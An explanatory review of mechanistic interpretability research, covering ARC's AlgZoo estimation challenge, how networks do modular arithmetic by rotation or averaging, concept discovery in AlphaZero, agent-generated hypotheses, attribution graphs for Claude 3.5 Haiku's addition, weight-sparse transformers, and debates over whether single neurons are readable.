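The last three neurons each hold a maximum minus the latest number, which is 5 in the bottom row. Adding the 5 back gives 9 for n7, the maximum of the whole list; 9 for n6, which leaves out the second-to-last number; and 6 for n1, which leaves out the third-to-last. Only leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum, and the new maximum is the second-largest number. The task therefore requires values like these, which ARC calls leave-one-out maxima.

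The researchers extended the idea by hand-building a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But this network needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the task differently.

The researchers could not turn these findings into an estimate of how much of the network they had explained, for three reasons. First, most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so one can't study them a few at a time. Second, the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the version built by hand. Third, the weights in the five lines of code are only approximately 1, −1 or 0, and they did not calculate how much the resulting errors matter. These errors grow as one adds more complicated neurons.

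They expect that a solution would have to combine features like these with the method they used for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this. They have publicly challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and say that success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough.

### Attempts by readers and by AI agents

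Several people attempted the challenge in the comments on the post. One found that the inputs neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from other neurons depend almost entirely on three quantities: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula using these accounted for 99.2% of the variation, but only about 95% in some subsets. The formula describes what the neurons respond to, but only partly how the weights produce that response. The analysis left ten neurons unexamined.

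Martin Keane instead simplified the inputs by replacing every number except the largest two with zero. The network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged its performance, so there was no small circuit to isolate. The network also seemed to encode its answer in two ways, depending on which of the two largest numbers came first. A later description in the same discussion has the network's state moving along a spiral as it reads the list, with its angle recording a position.

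ARC replied by asking for a mechanistic estimate, which would deduce these regularities from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. Keane got closer by working out which neurons are on at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the computation is linear. However, his formula takes only the two largest numbers and their timing as inputs. The network makes no errors on such inputs, so the formula can't account for the 4.7% of lists that the network gets wrong, which a mechanistic estimate has to do.

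The challenge appears to remain open. AI agents are obvious candidates to solve it because they can now do a great deal with small networks. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems that required it to build, change or analyse a small network, with at most 50 runs of the network. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 256 of the 271 in which the answer also depended on stated statistical assumptions, such as normally distributed inputs. It solved 514 of the 742 problems graded with real data it had not seen.

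A network from AlgZoo most resembles the second group, but the challenge may be harder than this resemblance suggests, because nearly all of Astra's failures involved trained weights. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, Astra had relied on unchecked false assumptions, such as that a non-linear network was linear. Assumptions like this can easily spoil a mechanistic estimate too. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's problems also had fixed pass marks, so solving one did not require doing better than sampling.

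Size alone is probably not the obstacle. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools, but did worse at 3,457.

### Progress on networks with random weights

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for analyzing untrained networks without running them. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics layer by layer, such as the averages of the activations and how they vary together. For MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. In a trained network, more complicated statistics can become important, and the method does not yet include a way to identify which ones to track.

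Even when a network's weights are random, sampling can be hard to beat. ARC ran a contest with AIcrowd to improve on ARC's estimates, and the first phase used MLPs with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry reports that formulas alone did worse than carefully chosen samples. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value, and calculated that even this perfect version would have placed only about fifth. Most of the late write-ups disclosed that AI agents had run the experiments. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a deadline of 17 October 2026 for the second phase, which used wider networks with half as many layers. In jamesrahenry's measurements, this kind of shape favours formulas.

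### Whether the standard is too strict

A person can learn useful things about the 432-weight network without being able to estimate its accuracy. Anyone who has read the five lines of code knows which neurons store the running maximum. They can predict what should happen if those neurons are overwritten, then overwrite them to test the prediction. The researchers at ARC knew enough to design a more accurate network. They seem to have explained at least something about the original, and ARC itself says only that its explanation is incomplete.

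Surprise accounting can also undervalue a partial explanation. In the circuit of logic gates, noticing the pattern of NOT gates lowers the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, although the complete explanation depends on it. The leave-one-out maxima could be similar. A poor score shows that an explanation is incomplete, but it is a weak guide to how much is missing.

Comparing an estimate with sampling has a different drawback, because the difficulty of the test depends on how often the network fails. The ten-weight network makes mistakes so rarely that measuring them by sampling takes a great many runs. The 432-weight network fails on about one list in 21, so a thousand runs give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A developer who wanted only that number would have no reason to study the weights. The comparison is still worth making as practice for rare failures,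 where sampling is useless, and ARC cares about it mainly for this reason. The summary of a talk on that work, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition with a direct link to practical value.

The best argument for a strict standard is that researchers easily overrate a partial explanation. Wu and colleagues' permutation networks, for example, all fitted the published descriptions of their neurons but did not all work in the same way. An estimate that has to account for the whole network would expose what such descriptions leave out. ARC adds that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully should first be able to understand these networks. This is less convincing, because a language model might find the second-largest number by a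 more readable procedure than a network with 16 recurrent neurons does. The argument also doesn't apply to researchers who want only a partial understanding of large models.

An explanation could also meet the standard without helping a person understand the network. ARC expects a full explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long and as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use it to produce the estimate. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. In an audit meant to produce a readable program, a good estimate is a check that the program is complete, but it does not show that people can read the program.

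It is also unclear whether anyone can meet the standard for trained networks much larger than the one with 32 weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC says that there is no non-trivial case yet in which they fully understand how to turn a network's learned structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

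## When the procedure is one nobody had thought of

ARC researchers recognised a running maximum in their 432-weight network because they knew what to look for. When a network uses a procedure nobody has written down, an audit can stall for four reasons.

The auditor may have no candidate program to test. Interchange interventions and compact proofs test an explanation but do not supply one, and the network's behaviour may offer few hints. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle based on a network the trading firm had designed. Solvers received all the weights, but the network outputs 0 for almost every input, so running it reveals very little.

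The auditor's language may also lack an operation that the network uses, which leaves part of the translation inside an unexplained matrix or MLP. The network's variables may not correspond to any human concept, so an auditor can calculate a variable's value without knowing what it stands for. Finally, the procedure may have no short description, because the network handles its inputs as many special cases.

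These problems are easy to confuse, because a network that uses one operation missing from the language can look like a mass of special cases until someone adds that operation. This happened with networks that do modular arithmetic, the area where researchers have made the most progress on unfamiliar procedures.

### Adding by rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

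A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too large. The network instead places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On one of its circles, each step from a number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. To add 50 and 80, which make 130 and therefore 17 modulo 113, it combines these angles:

| Number | Angle |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 70.1° |
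| 80 | 328.1° |
| Sum of the angles, less a full turn | 38.2° |
| 17 | 38.2° |

Nothing has to be subtracted at 113, because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and it can add two angles x and y with the standard identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Each possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and the summed angle. The score is 1 if the angles match and lower otherwise.

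One circle is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. On the circle above, 25 is only 3.2° away from 17, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of a turn divided into 113. If all five carried equal weight, the scores would be:

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
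| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues found this procedure after noticing that attention and neuron activations rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. They took the weights that turn each number into activations and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent, and the rest of the network used 5 of them. Cosines and sines produce such waves, so the trigonometric identities were a natural guess.

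Further tests supported the guess. Five cosines, one for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with them lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Averaging instead of rotating

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this procedure the clock and looked for it in other networks. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs. Attention can help with this because its shares depend on the inputs and multiply what it copies. The researchers trained a network to add modulo 59 with attention fixed at equal shares. The network still learned the task, but two measurements ruled out that it was using the clock.

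In the clock procedure, small changes to the first and second inputs generally affect an answer's score in different ways. In this network, the effects were nearly identical, with a similarity of 99%, compared with 33% in a network with ordinary attention. The right answer's score also depended on the difference between the two inputs, whereas the clock formula gives the right answer the same score for every pair of inputs.

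A procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza explains both findings. It averages the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all make 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4, though closer to the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite, so all three are on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

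Since both ends of a line stand for the same answer, the network needs an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute. With w as the angle of one step, a circle gives the answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't be used to tell their sums apart. Using several circles solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they left it three. The network with ordinary attention was still 100% accurate with three circles.

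For each circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%. An auditor who knew only the clock formula might have concluded that it was correct and that the rest was noise. But even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still account for 8/π², or 81%, of the variation, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that averages out over many inputs. This is good evidence that people can mistake an unfamiliar procedure for a familiar program. The best protection is to test inputs for which the candidate formulas give different scores, such as numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

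The clock algorithm was the wrong candidate, but it was still useful because it made exact predictions about gradients and scores. The failure of those predictions pointed to the pizza algorithm. A vaguer hypothesis, such as "the network uses circles", would have passed the same tests.

### One algorithm or several

Later researchers doubted that the clock and the pizza were separate procedures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

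A network that adds modulo 113 can't use exact remainders in this way, because 113 is prime. But each circle narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on it, such as 9, 17 and 25 on the circle with steps of 14, and the other circles rule out the wrong ones. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the correct answer to score clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number used by trained networks grew in the same way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account, in which many neurons with different frequencies and offsets each contribute a biased score, and the biases cancel when the scores are added.

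Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally in these networks at all. They start from the finding that a neuron in the first MLP layer receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are offsets fixed by training. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons on one circle depend only on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the neurons preserve both points separately. Neither case produces the clock's rotated point. In hundreds of trained networks, the offsets were nearly equal whenever the architecture used attention. The researchers also examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in what the neurons on one of its circles received, and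 these numbers formed the same disc as in a pizza.

This evidence concerns what enters the MLP, and the networks may still differ later on. Nanda and colleagues found a 95% fit, higher than the 81% expected from a pure pizza, so their network's outputs do resemble a clock's. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared also made different errors when reduced to a single circle. An auditor could reasonably say that the networks share an abstract algorithm, but this is a weaker claim than one that names the steps. The auditor could not use it to predict, for instance, which pairs a network with one circle gets wrong.

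The number of neurons in use is a poor guide to whether two networks follow different procedures. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and, in some of them, equalised the size of the training signal that each neuron in the first hidden layer received. This raised the effective number of neurons in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256. In their checks, they found the same wave-based computation with and without the equalised signal.

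### Multiplication that looked dense

When researchers applied the same Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime, the networks seemed to need all the frequencies rather than a small set, which suggested a much less readable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order for the transform.

Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so two of these numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. For example, 17 is 3<sup>5</sup> and 40 is 3<sup>7</sup>, so their product is 3<sup>12</sup>, which is 2. Multiplying them directly gives 680, which also leaves 2 when divided by 113. Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and sorted the numbers by exponent before applying the Fourier transform. Four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512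 MLP neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, whereas none did when the numbers were in their usual order. The network apparently converts each number to its exponent and then adds exponents by rotation.

The length of a description therefore depends on the language. A description of this network would need all the frequencies in a language with only ordinary waves, but only four in one that also had discrete logarithms. D-RASP has neither as a primitive, so a translation would presumably leave both the exponents and the rotation inside learned matrices and an MLP.

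The result supports the hope that a strange procedure becomes readable once someone finds the right mathematics. But mathematicians had long known about discrete logarithms, which were a natural thing to look for in this task, and earlier researchers had already found them in a solution constructed by hand. Nguyen's evidence consists of patterns in weights and activations, so interventions would be a useful next step. The pattern appeared in only about 80% of training runs with different random starting points.

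Knowing the mathematics of a task is not always enough to explain how a network performs it. Nguyen also trained a two-layer transformer that raises one number to the power of another modulo 41 with perfect accuracy. Discrete logarithms turn this task into multiplication, but how the network computes the answer remains unclear. Zhong and colleagues found networks for modular addition that arrange numbers along lines or looping curves, which fit neither the clock nor the pizza procedure.

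### Chess concepts without names

Chess has no comparable theory, so an auditor of a chess network may find variables that no existing mathematics explains. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Nevertheless, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many strong correspondences between the network's activations and human chess concepts.

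Such correspondences may cover only part of what a strong network computes. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a chess transformer of grandmaster strength. Concepts such as control of the centre were detectable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use other concepts or store the same ones in a form that is harder to detect.

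Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that favours the chosen continuation over rejected ones at every step t:

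v · z<sub>chosen</sub>(t) ≥ v · z<sub>rejected</sub>(t)

Here z is the list of activations for the position at that step. Among the directions that satisfied this condition for a given set of continuations, they chose one with few large entries.

They then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether directions found in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than directions found in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

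Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts, three or four each. Without being told what the concepts were, they solved about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
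| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. The spread between concepts suggests it is at least 0.3, but even then the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less certain that the concepts caused the gain. The experiments with earlier versions of AlphaZero included a comparison group trained on random positions from its games, but the grandmaster study had no such group. The grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles reward counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue players of this strength look for such moves anyway.

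Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they may not be able to say what they learned. In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move exposes Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. But the method produces no written description of the concept, and Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common.

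The experiment suggests that people can learn from a network's variables without having words for them. An audit, though, requires someone who can predict what the variable will do. An auditor could ask a grandmaster to sort new positions by whether the concept applies, then compare the answers with v, and could also change AlphaZero's activations along v to see whether it stops following the plan. A verbal description would need the same tests because, as Schut and colleagues point out, any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have.

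### Many rules instead of one

Some networks may have no compact procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each help with some inputs. It links one neuron to results between 4 and 6 and to results that match the pattern 005. The answers this neuron promotes most include 5, 05 and 005.

A network can be running an algorithm even if each neuron only narrows down the answer. In modular addition, no single circle reliably determines the answer, but the circles all follow the same formula with different step sizes, so a short program describes all of them. A true collection of heuristics can't be described by a rule much shorter than the full list. As with a failed decompilation, failing to find a shorter rule doesn't prove that none exists, so an auditor can only report that nobody has found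 a short description in a stated language.

An auditor can still test the list by stating which inputs each rule covers, measuring how often the network follows it, and checking whether removing the neurons responsible harms the answers to those inputs and few others. Suppose 50 rules account for 90% of a network's answers and another 50 account for only 4% more. The auditor should report both figures and describe the inputs that no rule covers, since errors there would be the hardest to foresee. The auditor can also use the rules to explain individual answers, as Lee and colleagues did with their frequency-ranking programs, but can't assume that the rules will hold outside the tested domain, because no general principle connects them.

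### Hypotheses from AI agents

In 2026 several groups built AI systems to propose the hypotheses that auditors lack. *Mechanist* (2026) divides the work among four agents. One proposes hypotheses about a topic a person has chosen, another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third checks whether the results are robust. If they aren't, the fourth, helped by an independent review from GPT-5.4, decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment.

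Other systems start from the network's parts. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent has to propose a falsifiable hypothesis about what one component of a circuit computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes to later steps. If an experiment refuted an earlier hypothesis, the agent has to explain why that hypothesis failed. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also chooses which features to investigate and repeatedly refines its explanations of them.

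Agents can try far more candidates than a person can, which helps most when the auditor has no program to test. It is less clear whether they can recognise an unfamiliar procedure. If an agent applied only the usual Fourier transform to a multiplication network, it would have reported that the network used every frequency, however many experiments it ran. To find the procedure, the agent would have had to think of reordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Today's agents might well think of this, since their training covers discrete logarithms.

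According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools for examining a model's internals do not clearly improve the performance of interpretability agents. These tools include the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An agent that only observes a model's behaviour can produce explanations that predict new behaviour, but these explanations do not reveal the model's procedure.

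Researchers could test this more directly by training networks on tasks that, like modular multiplication, become simple only after an unusual change of variables. They would keep the change secret and see whether an agent finds it. The tasks would have to be new, because an agent that has read Nguyen's paper could explain the multiplication network from memory.

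## What can be established about large language models

Nobody has translated a large language model into a program. Audits of these models produce partial accounts of single behaviours, such as how a model adds two numbers or chooses a closing quotation mark. Most of these accounts leave some of the computation in the original weights. The Python programs for attention heads, for instance, predict where a head attends but not what it copies. A partial account can still be correct, but an auditor has to determine how much of the model and how many inputs it covers.

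### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which parts of a model influenced one another, and how strongly, while the model processed a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time.

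Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers did not use neurons as the units of the graph. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of millions of features of which only a few are active on any token. They then ran the original model on a prompt and held its attention shares and layer-normalization divisors at the values from that run. With these fixed, the direct influence of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

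influence of s on t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The researchers added the difference between the original's output and the replacement's as an error term. They then removed weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two main paths that run side by side. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Written as a program, this is roughly:

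```
rough  = approximate sum of the two numbers         (about 92)
last   = entry for 6 and 9 in an addition table     (5)
answer = the number nearest rough that ends in last (95)
```

The rough path can be off by almost 5 without affecting the answer, because the numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart. If the program is right, a somewhat larger error on this path should make the answer wrong by exactly 10.

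The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened in the original model. They suppressed or activated groups of features and checked whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. For example, replacing the features for 6 + 9 with those for 6 + 7 should change the last digit to 3 and leave the rough path unchanged, which would give 93. These checks are necessary because the replacement model is a poor substitute on its own. In tests on a smaller model, without error terms or fixed attention, it predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

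When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph contains no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. An auditor can treat the model's answer as a candidate program and test it. The schoolbook method has a variable for the carried digit, so if the model uses that method, setting the variable to 0 should change the result from 95 to 85.

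The researchers report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the addition example, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Each graph covers a single prompt, but some of the addition-table features were also active on other kinds of text, such as citations where a journal's founding year and volume number determine the year of publication. This suggests that the table is a general part of the model. The graphs treat the attention shares as fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. They support the claim that both paths contribute to the answer in the addition example, but they don't establish how often the model adds correctly or whether it uses other paths for other sums.

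### Training a model with few connections

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to read partly because nearly every unit in a layer has some connection to nearly every unit in the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and removed most of these connections during training by repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was not zero.

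To find the circuit for a task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. When sparse and ordinary models predicted text equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

One task was to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, much like the task for which Somani later proved a circuit correct. The circuit amounts to four lines:

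```
1. is_quote   = high at any quotation mark, otherwise low
2. quote_type = positive at a double mark, negative at a single one
3. copied     = quote_type from the position where is_quote is high
4. output     = double mark if copied is positive, otherwise single
```

Two neurons in the first MLP layer carry out lines 1 and 2, and one attention head in a later layer carries out line 3. The circuit still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the model. The model failed at the task after they removed the circuit, so it had no other way to do the task.

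Another circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The average gets smaller as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would make errors on long lists, and they used this to construct inputs on which it failed. The decompiled bracket-matching program also relied on an average, which suggested the same kind of weakness.

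The main drawback of sparse models is that they need far more computation, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of similar ability. They had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large language models have many billions. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with maps that translate the activations of one into those of the other. An auditor could then read the sparse model and test its steps in the ordinary one. Such a map is an alignment map, though, so the auditor would have to make sure that the map doesn't itself perform the computation being attributed to the ordinary model.

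### Whether single neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire and a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in October 2026 that people can mostly read the neurons of ordinary models, which would make attribution graphs and sparse training less necessary. A neuron can have one role when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, so Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

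Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He also thinks researchers misread the early evidence from vision networks. That evidence had convinced many of them, including him, that networks put unrelated concepts into one neuron when they run out of space. Much of it came from the vision network InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained the network with an improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

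On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first responded to one thing and then to others related to it. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

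*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests whether the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, this would lower the probability it typically gives to the correct next token by about 6%.

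Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description that is too broad can pass it. For example, if a neuron fires only on Colorado, the description "western states" would still be enough to distinguish its passages from random text. A stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with activations simulated from its description. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a repair could achieve.

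An MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them. It reports a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated jobs, but its effect is the same in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

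The J-lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. It does this by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version removes most of this noise.

### How many neurons an auditor would have to read

Goodfire's 7.8% comes from a single model. A group that publishes as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises about twentyfold.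 The number also rose in the other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

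The 7.8% also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its neurons. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If one instead ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss.

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives only certain tokens, so the router may make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The group has not tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

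These results don't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but they do affect what follows from it. A larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons on any given token, but the effort needed to read a computation depends on the number of active neurons.

Another objection concerns the texts used in these tests. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour in new situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Loss can rise slightly on average on ordinary text but sharply on rare prompts, and a weak activation that hardly matters in most texts could still be decisive for a hidden behaviour.

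Single neurons may also be too small a unit, because a neuron can be readable by itself and still work mainly as part of a group. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) presents a method that splits MLP activations into groups of neurons that fire together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered the model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did, and groups with related meanings shared combinations of neurons.

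### From readable neurons to a procedure

Olah thought that finding a network's variables was arguably the central task in reading it as a program. If most neurons are readable, researchers are much closer to having those variables, but they would still need the code that connects them.

For example, an auditor can use the description of the neuron for John to predict that it will promote "John" when it fires on a question about the fourth Gospel, but not to work out how the model got from the question to that neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. To find the procedure, an auditor would have to trace how these neurons activate one another and determine which can substitute for the others.

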